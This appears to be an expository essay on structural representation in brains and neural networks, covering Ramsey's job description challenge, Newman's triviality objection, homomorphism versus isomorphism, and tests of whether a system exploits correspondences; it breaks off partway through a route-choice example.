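# Structural representations in brains and trained models, and whether their content is real or observer-relative

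## What a structural representation is and what the notion is for

A structural representation is a set of physical states inside a system whose relations to one another match the relations among the things they stand for, where the system relies on that match to perform some task. The standard comparison is a map, where the distances between dots match the distances between towns. Philosophers and cognitive scientists use the notion to explain what it could mean for a brain or a trained neural network to contain a representation of the world in more than a loose sense. Many of them consider map-like states the clearest case of genuine representation. Others think the notion fails under close examination. The philosopher Marco Facchin remarks in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* that the debate is now so vast that virtually every claim about the subject has already been made.

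Nearly everyone would agree that a street map represents a town, while the bimetallic strip in an old-fashioned thermostat seems only to react to the cold. The strip is made of two metals that expand at different rates, so it bends as the room cools until it closes a circuit and turns on the furnace. Its curvature changes with the temperature, much as the map's layout matches the town's, and both objects help to get something done. It is therefore not obvious what makes the map different. A good answer should also apply to states inside a brain, where we can't judge by what looks like a map.

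The vehicle of a representation is the physical state, or set of states, that does the representing, such as a pattern of ink or of firing across a group of neurons. The target is whatever the vehicle helps its user deal with, which for the map is the town. The content is how the vehicle presents the target as being, and it can be accurate or inaccurate. A map drawn before a bridge collapsed still has the content that there is a way across the river. A detector, also called a "receptor" or "indicator", is a state that reliably occurs with some condition and triggers a response to it. The thermostat strip is a detector, and the dispute is over whether it is anything more.

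The ink on a street map has its content only because people read it in a certain way. Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, gives the example of driftwood on an empty beach that happens to lie in the shape of a route to a nearby lake. The wood represents nothing until somebody uses it as a map. Philosophers call this kind of content derived, because it comes from an interpreter. But the thought that Columbus is the capital of Ohio appears to be about Ohio without anybody having to assign it a meaning. Philosophers call such content original.

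Explaining the mind in terms of inner maps requires the maps to have original content, because there is no one inside the head to read them. Daniel Dennett turned this into a dilemma in 1978. If every representation needs an interpreter with beliefs and goals, then a psychology of inner representations needs an inner interpreter, whose own beliefs and goals would need the same explanation. Dennett proposed breaking the interpreter down into simpler and simpler components until no intelligence remained to explain. This strategy leaves open how the simple components would have to use an inner state for it to count as a representation.

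### The job description challenge

Ramsey's job description challenge is to specify what a state must do inside a physical system to function there as a representation. The answer must be intelligible in physical or computational terms, and it must make the state's content relevant to what the state does. A biologist who posits a gene can describe what genes do, and other biologists can then look for the chemical structure that does it. Ramsey complains that people who posit representations in the brain rarely offer anything comparable. He compares them to a scientist who claims to have found a pump in some organ but can report only that the structure absorbs a chemical compound. That structure sounds like a sponge, so the scientist's theory is about sponges rather than pumps.

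Meeting this challenge is a different task from explaining where content comes from, and Ward (2026) distinguishes the two in restating the challenge. Ramsey illustrates the difference with a compass. The needle has the content it has because its position depends on magnetic north. The compass functions as a representation because a traveller uses the needle to tell direction. Someone could understand the magnetism without knowing that anyone uses it to navigate.

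An answer fails if it relies on an interpreter it doesn't explain, or if it is so lenient that everything qualifies. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed that X designates Y relative to a process if the process takes X as input and then behaves in a way that depends on Y. Ramsey points out that digestion takes beer as input and then behaves in a way that depends on the drinker's earlier meal, so by Newell's definition the beer designates that meal.

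Ramsey doesn't define what makes a job representational. He concedes that recognising one is a judgment call, guided by our ordinary notion of representation. This is the weakest part of his proposal. In its defence, he imagines a theorist who calls viruses and bacteria "representations" and then boasts of a representational theory of disease. The example shows that calling something a representation isn't enough to make it one, but it helps much less with borderline cases like the thermostat strip, where competent people may disagree about what is recognisably representational.

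Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, judges that detectors do not qualify as representations. This has wide consequences because neuroscientists routinely describe them that way. For example, certain cells in the frog's retina respond most strongly to small, dark, moving dots, and the researchers who studied them called them bug detectors. Researchers have described units in artificial neural networks in much the same way. Ramsey classes such states as relay circuits or causal mediators. They enter a particular condition when the world is a particular way, and this makes something else happen. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates the point with an automatic tap. Its infrared sensor turns the water on, as the handle does on an ordinary tap, and a plumber can fully understand the sensor without supposing that it stands for hands.

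Fred Dretske argued in 1988 that a detector comes to represent a condition when natural selection or learning gives it control over some behaviour because it detects that condition. Ramsey answers that something can be given a role because it responds reliably, without thereby working as a representation. For example, a gardener may plant a tree where its shadow will fall on a bench in the afternoon. The gardener uses the shadow's dependence on the sun's position to get shade, whereas a person who used the same shadow to tell the time would be treating it as a representation. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, adds the example of a gun's firing pin, whose position reliably indicates whether someone has pulled the trigger. Gunmakers include the pin for that reason, but nobody thinks that guns represent their triggers.

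These cases are persuasive, but they establish less than Ramsey wants. Morgan observes that they show only that being a detector with a function is not enough to make something a representation. Some detectors might still be representations for other reasons. For example, fruit flies have temperature-sensitive neurons that help them avoid extreme heat, and these neurons may also serve to inform the fly where the heat is coming from.

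Ramsey thinks map-like states have a better claim to be representations than detectors do, and he illustrates the contrast with toy cars that have to get round an S-shaped bend. One car has rods linked to the steering, and when something pushes a rod inwards, the wheels turn the opposite way. Another car has an S-shaped groove inside it, and as the car rolls forward, a rudder runs along the groove and turns the wheels. The rods are plain detectors. The groove has the shape of the road, which explains why the car stays on the road even though no mind consults the groove. Ramsey takes this to show that something can function as a map without anyone reading it.

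### A short history

Charles Peirce distinguished icons, which represent by structural similarity, from indices, which have a causal or law-like connection to their objects, and symbols, which have their meaning by convention. A map is an icon, while the metal strip in a thermostat is at most an index. The modern psychological version of the idea owes most to Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a small-scale model of reality in its head and try out actions on the model before taking them. Craik also saw that such a model need not look like what it models. For example, Kelvin's tide predictor, a device made of pulleys and levers, looked nothing like a tide but worked like one in the relevant respects.

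Morgan traces how the idea developed next. In 1970 Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman located the resemblance in relations among mental states, not in the properties of any single state. This answers the old objection that a mental image of an orange is not itself orange. The psychologist Randy Gallistel also required that causal contact with the environment sustain the resemblance and that the resemblance guide behaviour. In 1991 Chris Swoyer contributed the idea of a surrogate, a structure that one can reason with in place of the thing itself. Robert Cummins argued in 1994 that sophisticated thinking is possible because the mind can operate on something that shares the structure of what it is thinking about. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie described resemblance in terms of physical vehicles. They hold, as quoted in Lee and Calder's *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*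 (2023), that one system resembles another when the physical relations among its parts "preserve some aspects of the relational organization" of the other's parts.

### Four conditions, and how a map meets them

Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, assembled these pieces into an answer to Ramsey. The answer runs by analogy. Maps are representations if anything is, so an inner state that does for its system what a map does for a traveller will be doing a representational job. Facchin, who goes on to attack this account, considers it the most demanding one available. It holds that a vehicle V in a system S is a structural representation of a target T only if:

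1. V and T are structurally similar.
2. S exploits that similarity to guide its actions towards T.
3. V is separable from T, so that S can use V without T acting on it at the time.
4. S can detect errors in V.

A street map meets the condition of structural similarity because its points correspond to landmarks, and the spatial relations between the points correspond to those between the landmarks. It guides action when a visitor compares two routes on paper and walks the shorter one. To do this, the visitor has to respond to the distances between points, because recognising individual points wouldn't show which route is shorter. The map is separable from the town because the visitor can plan the trip at home, without any causal contact with the town. People can also find out that a map is wrong, and they stop trusting it if it keeps getting them lost.

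Lee and Calder describe the rat's "cognitive map" in the same terms. Cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for navigation, fire when the rat is in particular places. Rats appear to use the relations among these cells to find their way, plan routes and correct the map after a failure.

The paper map is a slightly unfair model, though, because a person does the comparing and planning and notices when the map is wrong. In a brain or a network, some other part of the machinery has to do these things, and the analogy helps only if one can describe that machinery without assuming a reader inside it. Ramsey's toy car shows how a representation might guide action without a reader, but the car can't detect error. If somebody straightened the road, the car would still steer an S, and nothing in it would register the mismatch. The groove therefore meets Ramsey's criteria for a structural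 representation but not all the conditions on Gładziejewski's list.

The requirement that errors be detectable suits predictive coding, the theory to which Gładziejewski (2016) went on to apply the account. According to this theory, the brain keeps predicting its own sensory input and revises its internal model when the predictions are wrong. It is open to dispute whether every structural representation must meet this requirement, and Facchin notes that some philosophers would drop it or the separability condition. Lee and Calder keep all four conditions but treat them as sufficient, not necessary, for being a representation, so a state that fails them may still represent in some other way.

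*Understanding Structural Representations* (Artiga, 2026) describes the recent literature as using the notion to oppose two views. The notion should pick out processes that representations really help to explain, against eliminativists, who would remove representation from the science of the mind. It should also exclude systems such as thermostats, against liberals, who find representations nearly everywhere. Artiga distinguishes several readings of the notion and doubts that any of them can serve these purposes.

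### Covariation and interpretation

The thermostat strip is harder to exclude than it looks. Its possible curvatures are ordered in the same way as the temperatures, so it is structurally similar to its target simply through covariation, the tendency of two things to change together. Morgan and Facchin both conclude that the distinction between structural representations and detectors does not hold, whereas Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, defend it. If the critics are right, either the strip counts as a structural representation or the map in the rat's head does not. In both cases, the notion can't do the job its supporters intended.

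Another doubt is about where the content comes from, since structural similarities are easy to find. In Morgan's example, a map of the New York subway might share its pattern of connections with some group of neurons in a reader's brain, but it plainly does not represent them. The intentions of the people who make and use a subway map determine which similarity counts. For a map in a rat's brain, Ramsey proposes that the scientist's question determines this. On this view, the map represents the rat's surroundings because the theory is about how the rat finds its way home. Morgan objects that rats' maps would then not have been about anywhere in particular until humans investigated them.

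Content is observer-relative if a state has it only because someone interprets the state that way. The driftwood's content is an example. Frances Egan holds a related view of the contents that cognitive scientists ascribe to the brain, which she treats as a gloss on a computational explanation. System-relative content depends instead on how the system uses a state and on what counts as success for that system, regardless of who describes it. Ramsey also hints at an answer of this kind, in which the rat's map is about the rat's surroundings because they shape the map and the rat uses it to steer.

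Some proposals combine the two. *Representation Re-construed* still counts detectors as representations but excludes Ramsey's absurd cases, such as the gun, with the background condition that scientists ascribe natural representations only to systems they construe as organisms. Whether something represents then depends partly on how somebody construes the system.

The doubt about covariation and the doubt about interpretation are independent. A state could be far more than a detector and still get its content from whoever is studying it. A simple detector could also have content that doesn't depend on anyone's point of view, if the way the system uses the detector is enough to fix that content.

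## The mapping between internal states and the world

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a formal definition of structural correspondence, which Artiga restates. Call the vehicles v₁, v₂ and so on, and let V be a relation that can hold between two of them. Let H be a relation that can hold between two things in the world. V on the vehicles corresponds to H on the things if and only if some function f maps the vehicles onto the things in such a way that, for every i and j,

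V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

The function f pairs each vehicle with exactly one thing, and "onto" means every thing is paired with at least one vehicle. The double arrow means "if and only if". On a map drawn at one centimetre to the kilometre, f pairs each dot with a town, V is the relation of being within 5 cm, and H is the relation of being within 5 km. Two dots lie within 5 cm of each other exactly when their towns lie within 5 km of each other. A person can therefore measure the map instead of the land, which makes the map a surrogate in the sense of Swoyer's *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* (1991).

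V and H don't have to be alike. The mathematician Max Newman illustrated this in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) with a group of people, some of whom know each other. A dot stands for each person, and a line joins the dots of any two who know each other. If A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and no other pair know each other, the drawing is a ring of four dots. Being joined by a line is nothing like knowing somebody, but the drawing and the group have the same structure by Newman's definition.

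### Isomorphism and homomorphism

An isomorphism is a structure-preserving mapping that pairs each vehicle with exactly one thing and each thing with exactly one vehicle, so the two sets must be the same size. A homomorphism also preserves the relation, but it can send several members of one set to the same member of the other. Shea requires only a homomorphism, so that two vehicles can stand for one thing. If a map has two dots for one town and they lie within 5 cm of each other, then H, the relation between the things represented, has to hold between the town and itself. H could therefore be "within 5 km of", but not "north of", because a town isn't north of itself.

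Maley, in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, also prefers homomorphism, but for a different reason. A thermometer might cover 0 to 100 °C with a column that rises from 0 to 100 cm in one-centimetre steps, giving it 101 possible heights. If temperature varies continuously, the range contains infinitely many temperatures, so they can't each have their own height. An isomorphism is therefore impossible, although the thermometer works perfectly well. One could divide the range into 101 bands and pair each band with a height, but Maley thinks this misdescribes what the thermometer measures, just as it would be wrong to say that stopwatches of different resolutions measure different kinds of time.

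Maley and Shea both call the mapping between vehicles and the things they represent a homomorphism, but they define it in opposite directions. Maley maps temperatures to heights in a thermometer, so many temperatures can share a height. Shea maps vehicles to the things they represent. Because a function gives only one value for each input, each height can correspond to only one temperature on Shea's definition, and 101 heights can't cover a continuum. The thermometer fits that definition only if it represents bands of temperature rather than individual temperatures. Maley's definition allows for such coarse vehicles but rules out redundant ones, such as two dots on a map for the same town. Shea's definition allows for redundant vehicles, and a brain is likely to have both kinds.

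Coarseness also means that the column preserves order only in a weaker sense. Temperatures of 20.1 °C and 20.4 °C may produce the same height, so Maley's statement that a lower temperature always has a lower height does not strictly hold. A taller column still always means a higher temperature, but the "if and only if" in the formal definition holds for this thermometer only when temperatures differ by at least one of its steps.

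Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, had relied on partial isomorphism, which pairs some members of each set one to one and leaves the rest unpaired. In response to Maley, Mallory now accepts that homomorphism is better, since there is no good reason to forbid redundancy. Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, thinks this distinction has produced more argument than insight. Mathematicians use many kinds of structure-preserving mapping, depending on which structure interests them. For example, the whole numbers and the fractions can be paired one to one, so the two sets are the same size. But no such pairing keeps both sets in their usual order, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions, while there is no whole number between 2 and 3. We can therefore say whether two sets are isomorphic only after specifying which relations the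 mapping must preserve.

### Why mappings are cheap

If any relation counts, structural correspondences are everywhere. Shea illustrates this with a group of macaques ranked by dominance. If there are five macaques, any five states of anything, such as five patterns of firing or the positions of five pebbles, can be paired with them one to one in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. For any pairing, we can define a relation V that holds between one state and another exactly when the first state's macaque dominates the second state's macaque. V then corresponds to dominance by definition. Each of the 120 pairings gives such a relation, and each ranks the states differently.

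The trick depends on what Shea calls a thin notion of relation, in which any set of ordered pairs is a relation. Five objects form 25 ordered pairs, including each object's pair with itself, so there are 2²⁵, or more than 33 million, relations among them. Hardly any of these have a name or make a physical difference to anything.

Maley makes the same point with a scrambled thermometer, which shows 0 °C as 12 cm, 1 °C as 44 cm and 2 °C as 5 cm. We can define an order for the temperatures that runs 0, 1, 2 °C and an order for the heights that runs 12, 44, 5 cm, and the mapping then preserves order. But as the room warms up, the column rises from 12 to 44 cm and then drops to 5 cm.

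Someone with a conversion table could still read each temperature correctly on the scrambled thermometer, but they couldn't tell from a taller column that the room is warmer. A slight misreading could also cause a large error, because neighbouring heights can stand for temperatures that are far apart. On the ordinary thermometer, misreading the column by one centimetre gives an error of only one degree. Mallory notes that noise does less harm in orderly systems, where small differences between vehicles mean small differences in content.

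Newman had raised the general problem in 1928, as an objection to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*. Russell had argued that we can learn only the structure of the external world from perception. We can't know what the causes of musical notes are like in themselves, for instance, but we can infer that they form a series corresponding to pitch. Newman replied that if we know only the structure of the relations in the world, we can say only that some relation gives the world a structure W. But any collection of things can be arranged to have that structure, "provided there are the right number of them". Russell's view therefore implies that we know only how many things the external world contains, and whatever follows from their mere existence.

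Newman shows how easily one can make up a relation. Given any four objects, one can define a relation that holds between x and y when x is the first object and y is one of the other three. Whatever the objects are, this relation gives them the structure of a hub with three spokes.

When applied to the brain, the objection is that some relation among a rat's neurons will always match the layout of its surroundings, as long as there are enough neurons. Isaac recounts that Hilary Putnam used similar reasoning about computation in 1988. Putnam argued that if someone divides the history of a physical system into a series of states and labels them after the steps of a simple program, the system counts as running that program. Anyone who searches without restriction for a mapping from a neural network onto the world is just as free to choose one that fits.

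Newman also saw that a claim about structure is informative when it concerns the structure set up by a "given, definite, relation". Suppose we order the five states by firing rate and the macaques by dominance before looking for a pairing. Only one of the 120 pairings now preserves the order. Finding it still isn't much of a discovery, because any two rankings of five items have one such pairing. But suppose we also fix the pairing in advance, perhaps because each state occurs only when the animal sees a particular macaque. The firing rates would then have only one chance in 120 of following the dominance ranking at random. With ten macaques, the chance would be one in 3,628,800.

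Nobody in this debate disputes Newman's mathematical result. It is a problem for claims that leave the relations unspecified. Replies to Newman differ on what justifies choosing some relations and ignoring the rest.

### Restricting the relations to real ones

Newman anticipated the reply that only "real" relations count, and philosophers have offered versions of it ever since. According to Isaac, Russell acknowledged the force of the objection in a letter to Newman and proposed "co-punctuality" as a relation that might hold among percepts and that we can also perceive. Scholars dispute exactly what Russell conceded. Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that the published text of the letter, dated 24 April 1928, is missing a crucial "not". Rudolf Carnap appealed to "founded" relations that are the same in experience and in the world. David Lewis replied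 to Putnam in 1984 that some relations are more natural than others.

In Maley's more concrete version, a natural relation is one that preserves the ordering of magnitudes. Heights and temperatures already have an order, so we don't have to invent one for either. Maley's *Structural and Analog Representation* describes these orderings as coming "for free". The scrambled thermometer fails the test because 12, 44, 5 is not the order of those heights. This test improves on a bare appeal to naturalness because we can check whether a mapping preserves the order of magnitudes without consulting anyone's interests.

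The restriction still admits many cases. Artiga describes a cell in a cricket's ear that switches on in response to the ultrasound of a hunting bat. Suppose the cell fires 50 times as fast when it is on as when it is off, and the ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary background noise. Both are relations between magnitudes, and one maps onto the other. But the cricket needs to know only whether there is a bat, and the ratio between the two firing rates doesn't seem to matter. Maley mentions a statue of Nikola Tesla in an office, and the statue's temperature probably varies with that of the air. The statue preserves the order of the air temperatures, but it doesn't represent them. Maley accepts this because the restriction is meant to identify a type of representation, not to explain what makes something a representation.

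The restriction may also exclude too much. Shea thinks it is too demanding to require natural relations on either side of the correspondence, and one of the book's examples suggests why. The sounds of the words "one", "two" and "three" have no order of their own. When a child learns to recite them, each word tends to bring the next to mind. The child can then use this new relation among the words to count. If the learned order is considered natural, then which relations are natural depends on what the system has learned to do.

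### Separating the mathematics from the theory

Isaac denies that the objection applies to isomorphism claims as scientists make them. He argues that these claims work on two levels, like an allegory. *Animal Farm* is a story about animals and also a story about political power, and not every detail of one has a counterpart in the other. On the mathematical level, an isomorphism claim is about two exact models, and one can prove or disprove it. On the theoretical level, the claim is that the vehicle and the target each have some distinguished elements and relations, and that these mirror each other for a reason, such as a mechanism that produces the mapping.

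Isaac accuses Newman and Putnam of confusing these levels. A mathematician building a model can define any relation, but it doesn't follow that the modelled thing has a corresponding structure for us to discover. Similarly, we could rearrange the fractions to match the order of the whole numbers, but this wouldn't prove that the usual order of the fractions matches it, because the question was about the order they had before we rearranged them.

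The work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel illustrates how this constrains research. In the late 1950s they inserted electrodes into the primary visual cortex (V1) of cats. They knew that nerve pathways connect the retina to V1, so they expected a mapping from the visual scene to the cells, but they didn't know which features the cells responded to. They showed the cats light spots, dark spots and various images without success. Then they pushed a slide too far into the projector, a line moved across the screen, and a cell fired. Hubel and Wiesel had to find a feature that affected the cells through the eye, rather than simply declare that the cells mirrored spots.

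This is a good account of how a claim of isomorphism can be wrong, which a trivial claim could not be, but it is less satisfying on why some relations count. Isaac thinks they count because we have already accepted them as candidates, which he describes as a modelling choice, and not because they have a special metaphysical status. That may be enough for a scientific theory, where scientists can make the choice, but no one makes it for a rat's brain. Isaac says that for mental representations the constraints are physiological, ecological and evolutionary, but he doesn't develop this, and a theory of original content would need it. Requiring a mechanism doesn't explain why only some relations count either, because a mechanism also connects the temperature of the office to that of the statue.

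### Putting the burden on use

One can also accept that correspondences are everywhere but deny that this matters. On this view, Nelson Goodman's complaint that resemblance is too common to explain representation applies only to resemblance that nothing uses. Shea argues that the mere existence of a mapping is too insubstantial to help a system do anything. He notes that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded, under some mapping, to the towns, mountains and rivers of India. The British still surveyed India, and the survey gave them maps on which distances that people can easily see correspond to distances that mattered to the colonial government.

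Shea therefore restricts both sides of the correspondence. The system's own processing has to be sensitive to the relation V, and H has to be significant for the tasks the system performs. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski express a similar idea when they describe structural similarity as a "fuel of success" for the system that uses it.

The alarm calls of vervet monkeys show a correspondence that fails this test. The monkeys have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes, so a relation among the three calls corresponds to "higher than". But a monkey that hears the eagle call responds to its sound without comparing it with the other calls, so the correspondence makes no difference to the monkeys.

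An appeal to use could bring the triviality back if too much counted as use. Suppose we connect the scrambled thermometer to a heater with a table of instructions: full power at 12 cm, slightly less at 44 cm, and less again at 5 cm. The heater works well, and the heights, ordered by how much power they trigger, match the order of the temperatures. If that were enough, we could make any set of states correspond to anything by programming suitable responses. Shea excludes such cases by requiring that V exist independently of how later processes react to each vehicle. He makes this point against Randy Gallistel, who allows an isomorphism to depend on an "interpretive code". In the heater, each height triggers its own instruction, and the relations among the heights are not used.

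This is the most successful reply. It excludes the pebbles and the vervets' calls, includes the count words once a child has learned to use their order, and doesn't require us to sort all relations into natural and unnatural ones. But it makes structural representation harder to identify. However well a set of states matches the world, we can't establish that it is a structural representation without knowing what the rest of the system does with the relations among those states.

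### Is structural representation just analog representation?

Maley's restriction to magnitudes belongs to a larger thesis, that "structural representation" and "analog representation" are two names for the same thing. Philosophers have mostly discussed analog representation in connection with instruments and computers, and structural representation in connection with brains. According to Maley, R is an analog representation of a quantity Q, with resolution r, if it meets these conditions:

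1. R has some property P whose magnitude specifies the magnitude of Q.
2. P is a monotonic function of Q, and this function is a homomorphism from Q to P.
3. An increase or decrease in P reflects an increase or decrease in Q, but a change in Q shows up in P only if it is greater than r.

For the thermometer, P is the height of the column, Q is the temperature and r is one degree. "Monotonic" here means that the height never falls as the temperature rises. A digital thermometer doesn't meet these conditions, because the digits "74" aren't greater in size than the digits "73" in the way that a 74 cm column is taller than a 73 cm one. The change doesn't have to be smooth, so a clock whose second hand moves in ticks is still analog.

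A neuron's firing rate can be analog in the same way, for example when it rises with the intensity of a stimulus. Maley's other example is less straightforward. Some visual cells fire fastest when a line is at a certain angle, and slow down as the line tilts away in either direction. Their firing rate is monotonic in the size of the tilt but not in the angle itself, so a single cell can't indicate which way the line is tilted.

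Maley argues that a map differs from a thermometer only in the number of dimensions. The height of a thermometer's column varies over time, while the shade of grey in a black-and-white photograph varies from left to right and from top to bottom. The photograph preserves both the arrangement of the points in the scene and the amount of light at each point. A simple floor plan preserves only the arrangement. Simultaneous readings from many thermometers laid out across a region make a heat map, and a series of photographs makes a video. Maley uses these cases against Facchin, who had distinguished map-like representations, which are single vehicles, from graded sets of indicators, such as the heights of a thermometer's column. Maley thinks it would be odd if one thermometer counted as many vehicles and a map made from many thermometers counted as one.

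The cases seem continuous, and the proposal explains why it has been so hard to draw a sharp line between maps and thermometers. It is less clear that every structural representation preserves magnitudes. The London Underground map distorts distances but preserves the connections between stations. In Newman's drawing of acquaintances, a line is either present or absent. Maley could answer that the number of stops between two stations is a magnitude, and so is the number of acquaintances that link two people. But if counting steps along any network is enough, the restriction to magnitudes excludes far less than it first seemed to.

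Mallory objects that a system can have analog structure without structurally representing anything, because structural representation occurs only when the relations among the vehicles play a role in computations about the relations among the things they represent. Mallory distinguishes the number of ways a medium can vary from the number of those ways that the system's operations are sensitive to. We could add any number of dimensions to the medium without adding an operation that uses them, and the added structure would be available but would represent nothing.

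Mallory illustrates this with two kinds of language model, both of which encode words as vectors, or lists of numbers. A recurrent network compresses what it has read into one vector and has no operation for comparing the vectors of different words. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, has components called attention heads that compare two vectors by computing their dot product, a number that depends on the vectors' lengths and on how closely they point in the same direction. Mallory concludes that attention heads can exploit information in the relations among vectors that a recurrent network leaves unused.

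Some of this disagreement is about words. Maley sets aside the question of what makes something a representation, and wants to separate representations from the computations that operate on them. A simple wind gauge and the Norden bombsight, a wartime aiming device with thousands of moving parts, both represent wind speed by a magnitude, but the bombsight does far more with it. Maley also agrees that a mechanism can exploit a correspondence only if it can detect the relation between the vehicles. When it can, it can use the preserved order to make valid inferences about the target.

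Accounts still differ over V1, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. Maley compares this layout to a photograph and counts it as structural representation. Artiga points out that the layout may exist only because it saves energy, since cells that respond to nearby places tend to need strong connections, and long connections use more energy. If that is the only reason, one could move the cells without changing what they respond to or where they send their signals, and the animal would see just as well. Mallory's requirement gives the better answer here, because the distances between the cells would match distances in the visual field but would explain nothing about how the animal sees.

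## How a system uses relations among its own states

A system exploits a structural correspondence when its use of the correspondence helps explain its success at some task. Shea gives the example of a class list on which each name has a colour, from blue for a low test score to red for a high one. To find out how one student did, a teacher needs to look at only that student's colour. To pair strong students with weak ones, the teacher has to compare colours, and this works because colours far apart on the scale belong to students whose scores are far apart. The list is the same in both cases, but only the second use exploits the correspondence between differences in colour and differences in score.

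Exploitation requires relation-sensitivity and success dependence. Relation-sensitivity means that some component of the mechanism responds to the relation between vehicles, not only to each vehicle singly. Success dependence means that the system does better at its task when the correspondence is closer. The teacher meets both conditions, because comparing colours is a response to a relation, and the teacher would have matched the pairs badly if the printer had got the colours wrong.

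Shea had already made use a condition for content in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014). He also requires processing to respond systematically to the relation. The same relation should have the same effect whichever vehicles it holds between, and if the relation comes in degrees, the effects of those degrees should follow a common rule. For example, if the delay between two neurons' firing matters, then delays of one, two and three milliseconds should have effects that vary in an orderly way.

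Responding to a relation between vehicles is not enough for structural representation. When we look at something close to us, our eyes turn inwards. Shea supposes that one neuron's firing rate follows the angle of the left eye, another's follows the angle of the right eye, and a later process uses the difference between the rates to guide a reach. This difference is a relation between two vehicles, but in Shea's view it stands for the object's distance, not for a relation between the directions of the eyes. Although the angle between two lines of sight is itself a relation between directions, the reach succeeds because the difference follows the distance to the object, which supports Shea's reading.

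### Correspondences that make no difference

The relation that Shea finds among the vervets' alarm calls is an arbitrary set of pairs, but the example would work just as well with a relation we can hear. Suppose the calls for predators found higher off the ground happened to have a higher pitch. Pitch and height are both ordinary magnitudes, so this correspondence would satisfy Maley's restriction. But the monkeys would still not be using it, because a monkey that heard the eagle call would look up even if that call became lower in pitch than the leopard call, as long as it could still tell which call was which.

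Shea also mentions that processing in the rat's hippocampus is not sensitive to the colour of the cells. Suppose the cells for places further north happen to be slightly redder. A scientist could read the order of the places from the colours, but the rat's brain could not. This correspondence is further from being useful than the vervets' is, because monkeys can hear pitch and might learn to compare calls, whereas the rat would need an entirely new kind of mechanism to use hue.

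Sometimes an orderly set of vehicles is useful even though the system never compares them. A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance for the other bees, with more waggles for greater distances. Shea (2023), in *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure*, calls a family of representations organized when similar vehicles systematically have similar contents. Because the dances are organized, the bees need only one mechanism for all distances, and it will work for a distance that no dance has signalled before. A bee that miscounts slightly still flies to roughly the right place. But each bee responds to the number of waggles in a single dance. On the usual account it doesn't compare that dance with another, so the relations between dances don't represent anything.

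The same article describes a circuit in which two neurons fire at rates that stand for numbers of objects, and a third fires at the sum of their rates. The circuit performs a useful computation on two vehicles at once, but it does not use the relation between them to represent a relation between the numbers. The third neuron fires at 40 whether the first two fire at 10 and 30 or both fire at 20, so the difference between their rates can change from 20 to zero without affecting the output.

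It can be impossible to tell from a system's representational vehicles alone whether it exploits a correspondence. Ramsey's toy car with the groove resembles an earlier example from Robert Cummins, in which a pin runs along a slot in a card and steers the wheels. Cogs on the rear axle pull the card through the car as it moves. The car cannot detect where it is, so the pin must start in the right position. After that, the car stays on course because distances along the card correspond to distances along the track. Shea points out that the car would work differently if it constantly detected its location and set the pin accordingly. Each location would then produce a pin position, and each pin position would turn the wheels by a certain amount. The card would have the same shape, but the car would no longer exploit the correspondence between distances.

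### The intervention test

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, and separately Shea, propose similar ways to find out whether a system exploits a correspondence. In Artiga's version of the test, we vary how closely the relations among the vehicles match the relations among the things they correspond to, while keeping each vehicle paired with the same thing. If the system is more likely to succeed when the match is closer, we have some evidence that it uses the correspondence. Keeping the pairing intact is important. If we disrupted a rat's map so badly that its neurons fired in the wrong places, the rat might get lost simply because it no longer knew where it was.

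Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine an experiment on a rat in a maze it has already learned. The experimenter would alter the tendency of the rat's place cells to activate one another, so that the pattern matched the maze's layout less well. If the rat uses this match to find food, it should get worse at finding it in proportion to the distortion.

They expect the opposite result from a thermostat. They imagine changing the metal strip so that its shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C. The thermostat would work as well as before, as long as this shape occurs only at 33 °C and puts the furnace into the right state for that temperature. They conclude that the similarity between the strip's possible shapes and the possible temperatures doesn't help the thermostat work.

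This conclusion depends on what else we are allowed to change. If the strip took a cold-weather shape at 33 °C and we left its switch alone, the furnace would come on in a hot room. To keep the thermostat working, we would have to rebuild the switch to respond to each shape separately. But if we are allowed to rebuild the switch, we should also be allowed to rebuild whatever reads the rat's map, and an elaborate enough replacement could send the rat the right way however badly we had scrambled the map.

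The fairer comparison leaves the later mechanism unchanged in both cases. The thermostat's success then depends to some extent on the order of the strip's shapes. But the thermostat still isn't sensitive to relations among those shapes, because the strip has only one shape at a time and no component compares that shape with another. The intervention test therefore can't establish by itself that a system exploits relations among its states. We also need to know how the mechanism works.

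Shea uses the test mainly to choose among several correspondences that a system might be exploiting. In one experiment, people learned to change a picture of a bird into a target picture by adjusting the lengths of its legs and neck. The distances between patterns of activity in their brains corresponded to how much the birds differed in these two lengths. These distances presumably also corresponded, less closely, to differences in leg length alone and in the overall size of the picture. Shea judges that a closer match to both lengths would help people most at the task, a closer match to leg length alone would help less, and a closer match to picture size would hardly help. The correspondence with both lengths is therefore the best candidate.

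The test does not always select the most accurate correspondence. Prey animals often run from noises when there is no predator, so a state that makes them run may match noise much better than it matches predators. But running has persisted because on rare occasions there was a predator. Shea admits that the test is rough and may sometimes give no clear answer.

### A system that chooses routes

A small example helps show what different interventions reveal. It uses Shea's simplifying assumption that a rat compares routes by activating the states for the places along each one, then takes the route whose sequence finishes soonest.

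Suppose the system is at place A and there is food at place D. It can reach the food through place B, which is 2 units from A and 2 units from D, or through place C, which is 3 units from A and 4 units from D. The route through B is therefore 4 units long, and the route through C is 7.

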